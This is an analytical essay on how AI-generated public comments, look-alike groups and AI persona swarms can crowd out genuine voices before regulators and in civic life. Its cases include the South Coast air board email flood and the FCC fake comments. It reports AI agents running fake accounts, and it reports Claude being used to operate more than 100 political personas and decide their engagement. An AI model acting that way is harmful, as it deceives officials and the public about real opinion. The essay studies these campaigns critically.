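AI systems can most easily stand in for volunteers by submitting written comments. Officials can't easily refuse these comments and seldom ask for proof that the sender exists. A US federal agency generally has to accept comments from anyone on a draft rule and answer the significant points before finalizing it. *SB 1159* (2026), an analysis of a California bill by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists similar duties in that state. State agencies must accept statements from interested people, and local bodies must let members of the public speak at their regular meetings.

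Staff typically read the comments, sort them by argument and write a summary for the people who decide. Elected board members and councillors often get the same emails directly.

A mass comment campaign, an organized effort to send officials many messages on one decision, can hurt other groups in two ways. It can use up the time staff have to read comments, so that they miss what an independent group wrote. It can also change the apparent balance of opinion, so that a board member thinks most of the public is on one side. Even an official who reads every message will misjudge public opinion if she mistakes fake senders for real ones.

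### A simple model of reading time

Suppose staff have time to read *K* messages and pick them at random from *N* genuine messages and *S* synthetic ones, whose named senders don't exist or never expressed the view. The probability that staff read any particular genuine message is then *K*/(*N* + *S*), up to a maximum of 1.

If 1,000 genuine messages arrive and staff can read only 500, chosen at random, each has a 50 per cent chance of being read. Adding 20,000 synthetic messages reduces that chance to 500/21,000, or about 2.4 per cent, so about 24 of the 500 messages staff read would be genuine.

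In a flood of comments, staff are much more likely to see an argument that many people make. If 100 people separately complain about the cost of a new boiler, the chance that staff read at least one of their letters is still about 91 per cent. A point that only one person makes, such as a plumber's warning that a certain type of flat lacks the wiring, has only a 2.4 per cent chance of being read. So a flood mostly hides facts that few people raise, which are often the most useful thing officials can learn from public comment.

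Staff can defend themselves by grouping identical letters and reading each text once. If the 20,000 synthetic messages come in *D* different versions, the chance becomes *K*/(*N* + *D*). The table uses the same figures as before.

| What arrives with the 1,000 genuine messages | Different texts to read | Chance that staff read a given genuine message |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 50 per cent |
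| 20,000 copies of one letter | 1,001 | Just under 50 per cent |
| 20,000 letters in 200 versions | 1,200 | About 42 per cent |
| 20,000 letters, each worded differently | 21,000 | About 2.4 per cent |

A sponsor who wants to defeat grouping therefore needs varied wording more than a large number of letters. Varied wording used to be expensive because someone had to write each version, but a language model can word 20,000 letters differently for very little money.

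Staff could respond by using a language model to group letters by argument instead of wording. If all 20,000 repeat the same dozen points, staff would have only a dozen entries to consider. The sponsor could then use software to add invented personal details, such as a sick parent or a failing bakery, so that each letter looks like new evidence. It isn't clear which side would win.

Real staff also don't pick letters at random. They will probably open one from a national charity or the gas company first, so established groups are less likely to be crowded out than the model predicts. A residents' association formed last month is at greater risk because staff won't recognize its name.

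Grouping letters does much less to correct the apparent balance of opinion. Suppose that 700 of the 1,000 genuine writers support a rule and 300 oppose it. If all the synthetic letters oppose it, support falls from 70 per cent of the messages to about 3 per cent. Staff can't fix this by counting all copies of a form letter as one person, because thousands of real people may have signed the same text. They would have to find out which senders are real people who agreed to write.

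### The South Coast air board

In June 2025, a flood of emails preceded a close vote at the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. After nearly two years of work, its staff had proposed two rules to reduce sales of gas furnaces and water heaters, which emit nitrogen oxides, a main ingredient of smog. Manufacturers would have had to raise the share of electric heat pumps in their heater sales to 30 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2036. The rules would also have imposed a fee on each gas appliance, starting at 50 dollars for a water heater and 100 for a furnace. People could still have bought gas heaters. The district estimated that the rules would prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths.

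The board received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, compared with the handful of comments an agenda item usually draws. On 6 June it rejected the rules 7 to 5 and sent them back to a committee.

The following February, the Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026) traced the emails to CiviClick, a company in Washington, D.C., that advertises itself as an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, the public affairs consultant who hired CiviClick, had already taken credit for the campaign in a sponsored article in *Campaigns & Elections*, a magazine for political consultants. According to Takemura, in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, Klink said there that CiviClick had guaranteed a number of messages, reached its targets early in two rounds, and made "a massive difference in turning the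 tide". Klink was advertising his services, so he had reason to exaggerate.

Nobody outside the campaign knows who paid for it. Klink did not answer the newspaper's questions about the client or the cost. He is a partner at California Strategies, a large lobbying firm whose clients include Sempra, the parent company of Southern California Gas (SoCalGas), which opposed the rules. The gas industry is therefore an obvious suspect, but California Strategies has more than 100 clients and Klink also runs his own firm.

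It is also unclear what AI did in the campaign, if anything. After the newspaper published its story, CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said that AI had not written these letters. He said other campaigns were using the company's letter-writing tool, and that the software also uses AI for tasks such as drafting web page descriptions. When asked how the messages came about, he cited confidentiality agreements. The district examined language patterns and technical data in the emails and found them suspect, but it did not conclude that AI had written them, according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*. Many later accounts treat all 20,000 as AI-generated, but the evidence shows only that they came through a company that sells AI tools.

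### Did the senders agree to write?

Whether the named senders had agreed to the comments matters more than whether a person or a program wrote them. To check, the district's cybersecurity team contacted 172 people whose names were on the comments. Of the five who replied, two confirmed that they had sent a message and three said they knew nothing about it.

The sample is much too small to show that most of the messages were false, as some writers have claimed because three of the five people who replied denied sending theirs. Even if the five were a random selection of senders, the true share of denials could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent at the usual level of confidence. They probably weren't random, because someone who finds a stranger's letter under her name has more reason to reply than someone who remembers sending it. If all 167 people who didn't reply had really written,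 fewer than 2 per cent of the sample would be false, equivalent to about 350 of the 20,000 messages, whereas nearly all would be false if none of them had.

Clevinger suggested the three people might have forgotten, since nearly a year had passed. That could be true of someone who had only clicked a button on a web page. A Sierra Club campaigner later reached four more people on the list, who also said they hadn't written, but the Sierra Club, an environmental group, had supported the rules.

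Some of the emails were strange. One thanked Wayne Nastri, the district's executive officer, for opposing a rule that his own staff had drafted. Several appeared to be from different people but came from a single CiviClick address. The shared address could have an innocent explanation, since an advocacy platform may send mail on behalf of its users.

Klink said his campaign had educated residents about the rules' cost and made it easy for them to contact the board. Clevinger said the campaign had contacted more than half a million people from CiviClick's database. If so, about one in 25 of them would have had to respond to produce 20,000 messages, which seems possible. CiviClick could settle much of the argument by giving an auditor its records of who clicked what and when.

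### Did the flood change the vote?

People inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. The district's spokeswoman would not say whether they had. Board member Janet Nguyen said she voted against the rules because they would penalize people by raising the price of appliances. That was also the campaign's main argument, but she could have reached that view without reading the emails.

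GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, an early version of the newspaper's story with a more confident headline, describes some of the many other pressures on the board. A federal appeals court had struck down Berkeley's ban on gas in new buildings in 2023. In the weeks before the vote, Bill Essayli, the region's federal prosecutor and a Trump appointee, warned the board that his office would challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances. About 250 people joined the meeting in person or online, and many of them objected to the cost. Legal Planet's *Why Do Heat Pumps Have a Bad Rap?* (2025), based on listening to dozens of the critics, describes them as badly misinformed, but the real estate agents and business lobbyists among them were real people.

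Local politicians had also turned against the rules. Klink counted almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups among the opponents. In *Southern California Air Regulators Reject Healthy Air Standards*, Earthjustice, an environmental law group that supported the rules, blames industry lobbying for this opposition and calls one of the main opponents, the Cost of Living Council, an astroturf group. It also says the industry had gotten the proposal weakened months earlier. Floodlight's *The gas lobby is weakening Southern California’s boldest clean-air plan in decades* reports that SoCalGas called its own outreach a regular part of any rulemaking.

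The emails would have had to change two votes to decide the outcome, since a switch by one of the seven opponents would only have tied the vote at six. They may have done so, but a board member who wanted to vote no could already cite a federal prosecutor's threat and dozens of unhappy mayors.

There is little evidence that staff overlooked supporters because of the emails. Environmental groups took part in the two-year process, spoke at the meeting, held up signs and won five votes. If the emails crowded these groups out, they did so by making the public look more hostile than it was. To measure that effect, we would need to know how many of the 20,000 people really objected, and we can't infer that from the five replies.

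### The calls for an investigation

In February 2026, environmental and health groups asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate. In March, 22 state and local officials made a similar request to Bonta and four district attorneys, according to the Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). Mary Nichols, who chaired California's air board for 17 years, argued in the Los Angeles Times that investigators should find out who paid and where the lobbyists got the names.

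Takemura reported in the spring that no formal investigation had begun, and by late August there was still no public sign of one. The Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers crack down on AI used in public comment* (2026) reported at the time that CiviClick still denied using AI in the campaign and supported SB 1159, the state bill against passing off AI messages as coming from real people. The Sierra Club was still asking the authorities to hold people accountable under existing law.

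### The Bay Area and North Carolina

Two smaller campaigns left clearer evidence about the senders. In Northern California, the Common Sense Coalition, a project of the Bay Area Council, used a platform called Speak4 to send emails to the regional air district. The council is a business association whose members include Chevron and other oil companies. The San Francisco Chronicle contacted people whose names were on the emails, and ten said they had not written them. One, Anthony Clewis of San Pablo, called his letter forged. The council denied using AI, although Speak4 advertises that it can produce custom letters with AI.

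*Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports at least 85 emails, a tiny number compared with Southern California. They urged the district to do more economic analysis before enforcing a rule to phase out gas water heaters. In spring 2026 district staff recommended waiting a year, and the council claimed victory. As with the South Coast vote, it is hard to tell how much the emails contributed. But 85 emails are too few to overwhelm anyone reading them, so if they mattered, it was because officials took them for the views of 85 worried residents.

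Green also found that Chevron gave the council about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026. The council would not say what the money was for, and Chevron did not comment. The Chronicle had exposed the disputed letters by the end of March, before that quarter began, so the payment is weak evidence that Chevron paid for them. It more strongly suggests that Chevron was supporting the council while the council lobbied for the delay.

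In North Carolina, a flood of emails seems to have hurt its sponsor. The energy company Williams wanted to lay 24 miles of new gas pipe alongside an existing pipeline and looked for local support. In 2025, the seven commissioners of Forsyth County received hundreds of nearly identical emails, one from an address that began with "sexdemon". E&E News' *How mass emails eroded support for a North Carolina pipeline* reports that two commissioners wrote back to the supposed senders, who said they hadn't sent the emails.

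The emails came through CiviClick. The campaign's supporters said that people had sent the messages themselves from a web page where they could check the draft first. But according to Carolina Political Review's *a fossil fuel company attempted to fake a grassroots movement* (2025), when commissioners questioned Mike Atchie, a Williams employee, he said that the senders had opted in on the basis that they supported energy infrastructure, and he did not confirm that each had agreed to the specific message. This may explain some of the California denials too, since someone who once ticked a box in favour of affordable energy might not expect a letter about water heaters to be sent in her name.

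### Before language models could write the letters

Sponsors could produce huge numbers of comments without modern AI. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecoms, proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites. The proposal drew more than 22 million comments. In her 2021 report *Fake Comments*, the New York Attorney General concluded that nearly 18 million were fake.

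The investigators used subpoenas and company records to trace the comments. Large broadband companies had funded a campaign for repeal that spent 4.2 million dollars and produced more than 8.5 million fake comments, at about 50 cents each. The campaign hired marketing firms to recruit real supporters with rewards such as gift cards, but the firms mostly attached the comments to names and addresses they already had or copied. The investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies knew. On the other side, a 19-year-old college student used software to file more than 7.7 million comments in favour of net neutrality under invented names.

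Most of these comments were easy to group. *Mass, Computer Generated, and Fraudulent Comments* (2021), a draft report from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure, cites a count of the comments in the docket. Only six per cent were unique, and some texts appeared hundreds of thousands of times. The data scientist Jeff Kao found a more sophisticated batch of about 1.3 million comments supporting repeal, which looked different but seemed to come from a single template with interchangeable phrases. He could still detect them because each put the same ideas in the same order.

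Two years later Max Weiss, a Harvard student, showed that a language model could avoid even that weakness. Idaho had asked the federal government for permission to change its Medicaid programme, which provides health insurance to people with low incomes, and the government was taking comments online. Weiss trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on comments about similar requests. He then used a program to submit 1,001 of the model's comments. The site accepted them all, and they made up 55 per cent of the 1,810 comments it received. When he asked people to tell his comments from genuine ones, they did no better than chance.

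Weiss's test was good evidence that synthetic comments could be accepted and pass for human ones. It couldn't show whether they would have influenced the decision, because he told the officials what he had done and asked them to remove the comments. The test also showed that one student with very few resources, using a model that is now badly out of date, could submit more comments than everyone else combined.

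Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists at Cornell, tested whether officials would respond to such letters. In 2020 they sent some 7,100 state legislators about 32,000 emails taking positions on six issues. Students wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3, a later OpenAI model, wrote the rest. Legislators replied to about 17 per cent of the students' emails and 15 per cent of GPT-3's. The difference was statistically significant, but a sponsor could make up for it by sending slightly more emails.

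A reply doesn't mean that a legislator changed her mind, and an aide may have sent it without thinking much about the issue. But the two kinds of letter together drew about 5,000 replies, even though they didn't really come from constituents, and each reply took time that an office could have spent on someone else.

Sponsors can now get varied letters without inventing senders. In The Contrarian's *I Typed ‘Block the Merger.’ AI Revised it to ‘Drop Your Opposition,’* a Californian described using a site run by Neighbors for Strong Communities, a group that doesn't name its funders. She wrote that the site's software drafted a letter in her name arguing for the opposite of what she had typed.

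### Do agencies discount mass campaigns?

A federal agency has to consider the evidence and arguments that people send, but it can legally adopt a rule that most commenters dislike, however many comments it receives. The government advises commenters that one well-supported comment is often more influential than a thousand form letters. The FCC made a similar argument when it repealed the net neutrality rules in 2017, saying that it had not relied on comments without substance.

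Research on the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) suggests that large agencies do work this way. In *Lost in the Flood?*, Steven Balla and colleagues (2020) studied more than 1,000 mass comment campaigns about EPA rules between 2012 and 2016. The agency generally gave these campaigns less weight than it gave detailed technical comments, both in its written responses and in changes to its rules. If this is typical, a company that buys 20,000 letters to a federal agency may be wasting its money.

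But these campaigns consisted mostly of identical or nearly identical letters, which staff could recognize and group. We can't infer from the EPA's habits in those years how it would treat 20,000 letters that each seemed to be written by a different citizen. The comparison also fails to separate the effect of volume from the effect of content. A form letter that says "protect our air" gives a regulator nothing to use, however many people sign it, while a technical comment may point out an error in a calculation.

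A flood of comments can also be useful without persuading anyone. The broadband campaign's organizers wanted to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for a repeal he already favoured. An official in his position can point to the comments, whether or not she believes them, when critics say the public is against her.

Discounting mass comments also hurts independent groups. A union or an environmental group may spend months persuading 5,000 members to sign a letter, because it relies on numbers rather than money. If officials learn to ignore large numbers of messages, that letter loses its influence along with the fake ones. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club told Planning Magazine that more AI comments would make all comments less credible, and that the checks agencies introduced in response would discourage real people from commenting. An industry that can also hire engineers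 and lawyers to write technical comments would lose much less influence.

### Objector

Real people with no hidden sponsor can produce the same overload. In Britain, a service called Objector helps residents oppose planning applications near their homes. According to a Guardian description quoted in the Assembly Committee's analysis, the software scans an application for grounds to object, ranks them as high, medium or low impact, and writes a letter. It can also write a speech for the planning committee and make a video to influence councillors.

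Hannah and Paul George, a couple in Kent, designed the tool after opposing plans to turn a building near their home into a mosque. They estimated they had spent hundreds of hours navigating the planning system. A developer can pay a consultant to do that work, so a tool like this could make planning disputes fairer for neighbours. Anyone who wants to build something unpopular, including a congregation with little money, would also face more objections.

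English planning officers, like American agencies, are supposed to weigh reasons rather than the number of letters, but they have to read the letters to find the reasons. Suppose 200 neighbours each send a polished objection citing several local policies, where most might previously have sent two angry sentences or nothing. If an officer needs 15 minutes to check each objection, the work takes 50 hours, more than a full working week on a single application.

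In the model, the extra messages are genuine, so *N* rises and *S* stays at zero. The chance that staff read any given message falls just as it would in a flood of fake messages. Checking senders' identities wouldn't help, because every sender would pass. A small association with one important fact to report could still go unheard, although this wouldn't count as crowding out by a sponsored group.

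### Which bodies are most exposed

A federal agency with specialist staff and a duty to justify its rules in court is fairly well protected against being misled about public opinion. It is less protected against the work of answering comments, especially if thousands of them each raise a slightly different point. Its political leaders may also welcome mass comments that agree with them.

Elected local boards, by contrast, get few comments, so a small campaign stands out, and their members have good reason to care what voters think. But in a small place, members can also check whether the messages are genuine. Two Forsyth County commissioners exposed a campaign for a pipeline by replying to the emails they received, and after that the messages probably did the pipeline more harm than good.

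Regional boards like the two Californian air districts seem most vulnerable to a false impression of public opinion. They make decisions worth millions to an industry, but most residents have never heard of them. The South Coast board has 13 voting members for 17 million people, so a member is unlikely to recognize the names on the emails or know what those people usually think. A few dozen letters may look like strong local opposition, and 20,000 may make the opposition look universal.

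Public bodies that must process every message by a deadline are the most likely to be overloaded. For instance, California gives public agencies ten days to decide on a request for records. Michael Silva, the vice mayor of Vacaville, told the Los Angeles Times that AI-generated requests were already slowing the city's replies to residents. A clerk there can't set aside a request just because it resembles earlier ones, since the law entitles each requester to an answer.

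## Synthetic supporters and the competition for members

Unlike officials who receive 20,000 emails, members of the public don't have to deal with the messages they get, so an independent group has to win their time, money and attention. A sponsor could compete for the same people with look-alike groups and synthetic supporters, meaning apparent backers who don't exist or real people whose stated views came from software. Most research on such campaigns is about whether they change opinions. But a group can lose members even if nobody changes their mind, because supporters may join a look-alike or never hear of the original.

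### How groups compete

Since the 1990s, political scientists have borrowed ideas from biology to study competition between groups. In *The Population Ecology of Interest Representation*, Gray and Lowery treat the lobbying organizations of an American state as a population whose limited resources restrict the number and kinds of groups. They wrote in *Life in a Niche* (1997) that when a field is crowded, more groups die and the population grows more slowly.

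Nownes and Bell explain the reasoning behind this theory, called density dependence, in *Can the Red Queen Help?*. When a kind of group is rare, its founders have to explain why it should exist, and each new group makes the next one easier to start. Once the public is used to such groups, this benefit runs out. Each newcomer then takes members and money that others could have had, and the pressure grows faster than the number of groups. As a field fills up, foundings should rise and then fall, while closures fall and then rise.

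Studies of labour unions, women's rights groups and gay rights groups support the theory, according to Nownes and Bell, but how crowding works is less settled. In *The expression of density dependence in state communities of organized interests* (2001), Gray and Lowery used more complete data to examine whether crowding discourages new groups or closes old ones, and their results differed sharply from their earlier findings.

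William Browne, who studied farm lobbies in Washington, argued in 1990 that many similar groups survive crowding because each holds a distinct niche, a narrow set of issues that the others mostly leave alone. For *A Niche Theory of Interest Representation* (1996), Gray and Lowery surveyed group leaders and concluded that exclusive access to members and money may matter more to a group than exclusive access to officials. If so, a rival that recruits a group's members may be more dangerous to it than one that floods an agency with comments.

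In *Interest Group Survival*, Haider-Markel tested the niche idea on the membership of five national gay and lesbian groups across the 50 states. He controlled for differences in income, education, local law and the number of potential members. Four of the five groups had more members in states where the other groups also had more. The National Gay and Lesbian Task Force's membership was about 0.35 per cent higher for each one per cent more members in the other groups. The fifth group, for gay parents, was so specialized that its membership showed no clear relation to the others'.

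Haider-Markel concluded that the groups had avoided direct competition by specializing. He expected the relation to turn negative once a field ran short of people to recruit. His data cover a single point in time, so something he didn't measure, such as local enthusiasm, could have raised membership in all the groups at once. These groups also broadly wanted each other's causes to succeed, unlike a hostile look-alike group.

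A group with a niche to itself may also face more pressure to do research. In the mathematical model in *A Demand-Side Driven Explanation of Niche Lobbying* (Lefebvre and Martimort, 2026), an official expects a specialist group to know its subject and suspects it of hiding bad news when it says nothing, so the group has to keep gathering evidence. When an opposing group covers the same subject, silence is harder to interpret and both groups can do less research. A look-alike tenants' union set up by landlords could therefore leave officials with less evidence, even if it recruited nobody. However, the model assumes that groups can withhold facts but not invent them, which is a poor fit for a sponsor of fake tenants.

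### When look-alikes cost almost nothing

Density dependence predicts that a wave of cheap look-alikes will make independent groups fail more often. A crowded field usually thins out as weaker groups close, but a sponsor has no reason to close a look-alike that costs almost nothing, so most of the groups that close would be independent.

However, the theory treats all groups in a field as interchangeable, a main criticism that Nownes and Bell discuss. A look-alike takes members only if people join it. Suppose 1,000 people each join one group in a field with *n* equally attractive independent groups and *s* look-alikes, and each look-alike attracts *w* times as many people as an independent group. Each independent group then gets 1,000/(*n* + *ws*) members. The table shows what happens when 40 look-alikes enter a field of ten independent groups.

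| How attractive each look-alike is, compared with an independent group | Members of each independent group |
|---|---|
| Nobody joins it | 100 |
| One twentieth as attractive | 83 |
| Half as attractive | 33 |
| Equally attractive | 20 |

Software can produce 40 websites in an afternoon, but those that nobody visits belong in the first row. Look-alike groups that hold meetings, answer the phone and help tenants deal with their landlords could do serious damage, but they would no longer be cheap to run.

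Browne's argument implies that how closely the copies resemble a group matters more than how many there are. One good copy could hurt a group more than 40 vague ones, and software can quickly imitate a group's name, design and list of causes. The group could move to a narrower subject, but too few people may be interested in it to keep the group going. A tenants' association whose members know each other as neighbours is hard to copy, but a national group whose supporters only pay and take part online is probably much easier.

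Look-alike groups could even help a new cause at first by getting people used to the idea that such groups exist. That benefit might disappear if people found out that most of the groups were fake.

### False consensus

AI swarms are the most discussed source of synthetic supporters. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents with lasting identities and memories. The agents pursue shared goals while varying their tone, adapt to people's responses, work across platforms and need little human oversight.

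Such a swarm could create a false consensus. Its agents join communities that rarely overlap, such as a parents' forum and a hunting group. They express the same view in each community's style and like each other's posts. Real users see seemingly unconnected people agreeing, take this as evidence for the view, and begin to repeat it.

Synthetic supporters could reduce an independent group's membership by making its views look unpopular, but only if people who already agree with the group conclude that hardly anyone else does and that joining would be pointless. People who feel outnumbered may instead join for that very reason. In the 15 months after Donald Trump's election in 2016, membership of the American Civil Liberties Union rose from about 400,000 to more than 1.8 million.

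An experiment in Hong Kong also suggests that faking consensus could backfire. In *Protests as Strategic Games* (2019), Davide Cantoni and colleagues asked university students about an upcoming pro-democracy march, then told some of them how many fellow students planned to go. Those who learned that more students planned to go than they had thought became less likely to go themselves. A group's supporters might therefore stay home if they see invented allies and turn out if they see invented opponents. However, the students received true information, and going on one march is a smaller commitment than joining an organization.

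Schroeder and colleagues call these harms conditional, don't claim to have measured them, and say that platform design and public scepticism could limit them. They also cite Russia's 2016 campaign on Twitter, where one per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the campaign's content and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues argue that the cost and pace of human labour held that campaign back, and that AI could remove those limits.

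Inga Trauthig, an expert on propaganda, is more sceptical. She says in Tiền Phong's *AI có thể đe dọa nền dân chủ* that AI targeting was available in 2024, a year with many elections, but propagandists used it less than scholars had predicted. She thinks this is because politicians are reluctant to hand their campaigns over to AI and because offline material still influences voters more. The first reason has since weakened, because AI agents ran several influence campaigns in 2026.

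### Distraction in China

The best-known measurement of fabricated posts covers posts written by people. *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction, Not Engaged Argument* (Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts, 2017) uses leaked emails from the internet propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district in south-eastern China. Government employees had emailed the office copies of posts they had written while posing as ordinary citizens.

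The researchers extracted 43,757 such posts from 2013 and 2014 and sorted them by content. They also contacted the owners of accounts that seemed to be doing the same work, and more than half of those who answered said they had experience with it. Extrapolating from Zhanggong, they estimated that the government fabricated about 448 million posts a year across China, roughly half of them on its own websites. This total is uncertain because it is based on data from one district.

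These writers hardly ever argued with the government's critics, though many people had assumed they did. In about four in five posts, they cheered for China, its revolutionary history or other symbols of the regime. They posted in bursts, including one after deadly riots in Xinjiang in the summer of 2013.

A group trying to rally people around a grievance could lose their attention through distraction, even if they still agree with it. An argument about a riot, for example, keeps readers thinking about the riot, while a hundred cheerful posts on another subject may draw their attention elsewhere.

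King, Pan and Roberts measured what the government posted and when. They did not measure how many readers the posts distracted, and censors were deleting other posts at the same time. In a 2013 study, the same researchers had found that censors left much criticism of the government online but deleted posts that could bring people together for collective action. So if a protest failed to gather support, the deletion of a call to meet could explain it even if the government's cheerful posts had no effect.

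The fabricated posts are therefore not evidence that a large volume of posts can defeat an independent group on its own. A company could now buy cheerful posts much more cheaply than the government could in 2013, but it couldn't delete a group's announcements unless it owned the platform.

### Copying a real group

The third mechanism, imitation, is closest to the risk in Browne's niche argument. A sponsor copies the identity of a real group or movement, attracts people who were looking for the original, and then steers or wastes their effort.

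The Russian company behind the 2016 Twitter operation did this before language models could write the posts. Its Facebook page Blacktivist posed as part of the American movement against police violence. CNN reported in 2017 that the page had about 360,000 likes, compared with about 301,000 for the verified Black Lives Matter page. But one person can like both pages, so Blacktivist's higher count doesn't show that Black Lives Matter lost supporters.

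A later case did harm real organizers. In July 2018, Facebook removed a page called Resisters, which it judged to be fake, along with an event page for a protest against a white nationalist rally in Washington. Five genuine pages had been helping to host the event. Because they had accepted a fake ally, their organizers lost the list of about 2,600 people who had said they were interested. Thousands of people still came to oppose the rally in August, while the rally itself attracted only a few dozen.

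### Retreat into closed groups

Synthetic accounts could also hurt independent groups without imitating or opposing them. Schroeder and colleagues write that people who suspect that much of what they read online comes from AI may trust platforms less, post less, or move to private channels. Those who stay may rely on follower counts and verification badges to decide whom to believe, and ranking algorithms may also rely on these signals. This would favor celebrities and large organizations and make it harder for new groups to attract attention.

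The retreat into private groups can lead to better conversations. Platforms also have a reason to stop it, because they earn money from people who stay and take part. But newcomers can't find hidden groups by chance.

Suppose an association has 500 members, loses a fifth of them each year and recruits 100 new ones, so its membership holds steady. Half of the recruits find it on public social media. If those 50 stop joining, membership will fall toward 250, the level at which the number leaving each year equals the 50 who still join. The association would still have about 330 members after five years, and each year's decline could look like ordinary bad luck. An association that recruits by knocking on doors would be much safer.

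### Real people, centrally written posts

Not all synthetic supporters are imaginary. Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues (2026), in *Puppets or partners?*, coined the term "cyborg propaganda" for campaigns in which many real people post AI-written messages that an organizer directs from the centre. A typical campaign works like this:

1. An organizer issues an instruction, such as to oppose a tax bill.
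2. Software writes a different message for each participant, based on her background and earlier posts.
3. Participants approve the messages and publish them on their own accounts.
4. The software tracks which messages do well and uses them to improve the next round.

Friends who read the posts recognize the person but can't see the organizer.

Kunst and colleagues point to LogiVote, a commercial platform that writes comments for users to post and has confirmed clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal. They also cite leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese firm, that describe a system for profiling political targets and generating propaganda. These cases are good evidence that the technology exists and has buyers. For some other platforms, Kunst and colleagues rely on advertising, which they treat as evidence of what the sellers claim they can do.

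This method needs real people, so it is more likely than a swarm to compete with independent groups for members. Messages cost almost nothing, but willing account holders are scarce. Kunst and colleagues describe how campaigns may ask users to report the political leanings of friends, relatives and neighbours so that organizers know whom to approach next. A person who posts twice a week for an app may feel she has done her share and skip the residents' meeting. Or the app may get her interested in politics for the first time and lead her to join several associations. Kunst and colleagues don't test which happens more often.

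Independent groups could use the same tools. The tools could help a few neighbours opposing a large developer, who might otherwise go unnoticed, and people who hold firm views but struggle to put them in writing. Kunst and colleagues accept this argument in principle, but set four conditions: poor groups must have access on much the same terms as rich ones, participants must be able to see who is behind the instructions, participants must be able to change the text substantially, and the operator must be publicly accountable. They think the commercial platforms fail all four.

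That verdict seems too sweeping for a paper with no tests of how people use these platforms. Still, the second condition is useful for telling a union from a front group. Unions have long sent members suggested letters, but the members know who wrote them and can vote their leaders out.

Kunst and colleagues describe their contribution as conceptual, and say that their case for regulation doesn't depend on showing that any campaign persuaded anyone.

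### How far recent campaigns reached

Recent AI campaigns have attracted sizeable audiences, though the numbers are uncertain. The Indian Express' *Iran and China create first-of-their-kind autonomous AI influence campaigns* describes operations in which hundreds of AI agents opened fake accounts and posted with little human help. Unnamed officials and researchers said nearly 80,000 people followed the Iranian accounts, which posed as Americans in the first half of 2026. Investigators traced two other campaigns to private companies in Israel, so companies as well as states can attempt this. One of them, IntelEye, said it had been running a safety experiment.

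Individual AI personas vary widely in reach. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2025) reported that Larissa, an invented young woman who promoted the far-right AfD in Germany's 2025 election, had 5,400 followers on X and 680 on Instagram. The following year, the New York Times found at least 304 fake pro-Trump accounts on TikTok. Some had more than 35,000 followers and single posts with over half a million views. The founder of an AI advertising company estimated that each post cost one to three dollars to make, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated influencers flood social media with pro-Trump content ahead of midterms*. TikTok said the accounts belonged to spammers seeking engagement and that it saw no sign of a covert influence operation.

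View counts can be fake too. Deschide.md's *Operațiunea Matrioșka și armata de boți a lui Putin* summarizes Bloomberg's analysis of 130 fabricated videos and newspaper front pages from a Russian campaign in autumn 2026. Posts often gained tens of thousands of views within an hour and then abruptly stopped gaining them, with few likes or shares, which suggests that bots did much of the viewing. One video from an account with 35 followers had 35,000 views. Most of the fabricated stories did not spread far.

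WSB-TV's *This political season, when you scroll down social media* (2026) reported one company's finding that inauthentic accounts posted up to one in four replies on X about Georgia's race for governor during some periods, including debate week. That could make it hard for people to notice a real group's replies. But the figure is a peak, and inauthentic accounts can be run by people rather than AI.

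Researchers also know only about the accounts they detect. Salon's *Swarms of AI bots are threatening democracy* (2026), by one of Schroeder's co-authors, describes how his team found more than 1,000 AI-driven accounts promoting cryptocurrency scams in 2023. Some had posted, by mistake, ChatGPT's refusals to write what their operators wanted. The team's bot detector could not distinguish the accounts from human ones.

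Older campaigns were easier to spot because paid posters cared little about the cause. According to *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world*, a 2022 study, many put little effort into distinct personas or varied behaviour, so they left similar traces in very different countries. An AI agent can vary its behaviour across 1,000 accounts, which a person would find tedious.

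In *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (PLOS ONE, November 2026), Grimme looked for patterns across many messages instead of judging each one alone. He planted GPT-written messages in real streams of posts, tested several detectors, and then grouped suspicious messages by user, time and topic. The method recovered the clear patterns in the planted campaigns. In posts from the 2024 American presidential election, it found growing amounts of AI-written content and coordinated activity. These results cover who was posting and how, so they don't show whether readers paid attention.

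In 2025, AI companies reported that influence campaigns using their models had limited success. Anthropic said in April that a commercial operator had used Claude to run more than 100 political personas for several clients. Claude also decided which posts the accounts should like, share or comment on. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real users, but none of their content went viral. In June, OpenAI's Ben Nimmo said that the operations his team had investigated generally hadn't won more engagement by using AI. Both companies have an interest in showing that they catch abuse early. They also can't see campaigns that run on freely available models, as the Chinese, Iranian and Israeli campaigns did in 2026.

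### Have independent groups lost members?

All these figures describe the campaigns and their apparent audiences. None measures a real group's membership, donations or turnout before and after a campaign, so they don't show that synthetic supporters reduced any of these. The 2016 turnout result concerns voters, and the large crowd in Washington in 2018 was a single event with no comparison.

Researchers could study this in an organization with many local branches. Suppose a campaign copies the branches in 20 towns and leaves the others alone. If membership then falls by 8 per cent in those towns and by 6 per cent elsewhere, the campaign may have caused about 2 percentage points of the decline. The comparison would be fair only if membership trends had been similar in both sets of branches beforehand, since a sponsor might choose towns where the organization was already weak.

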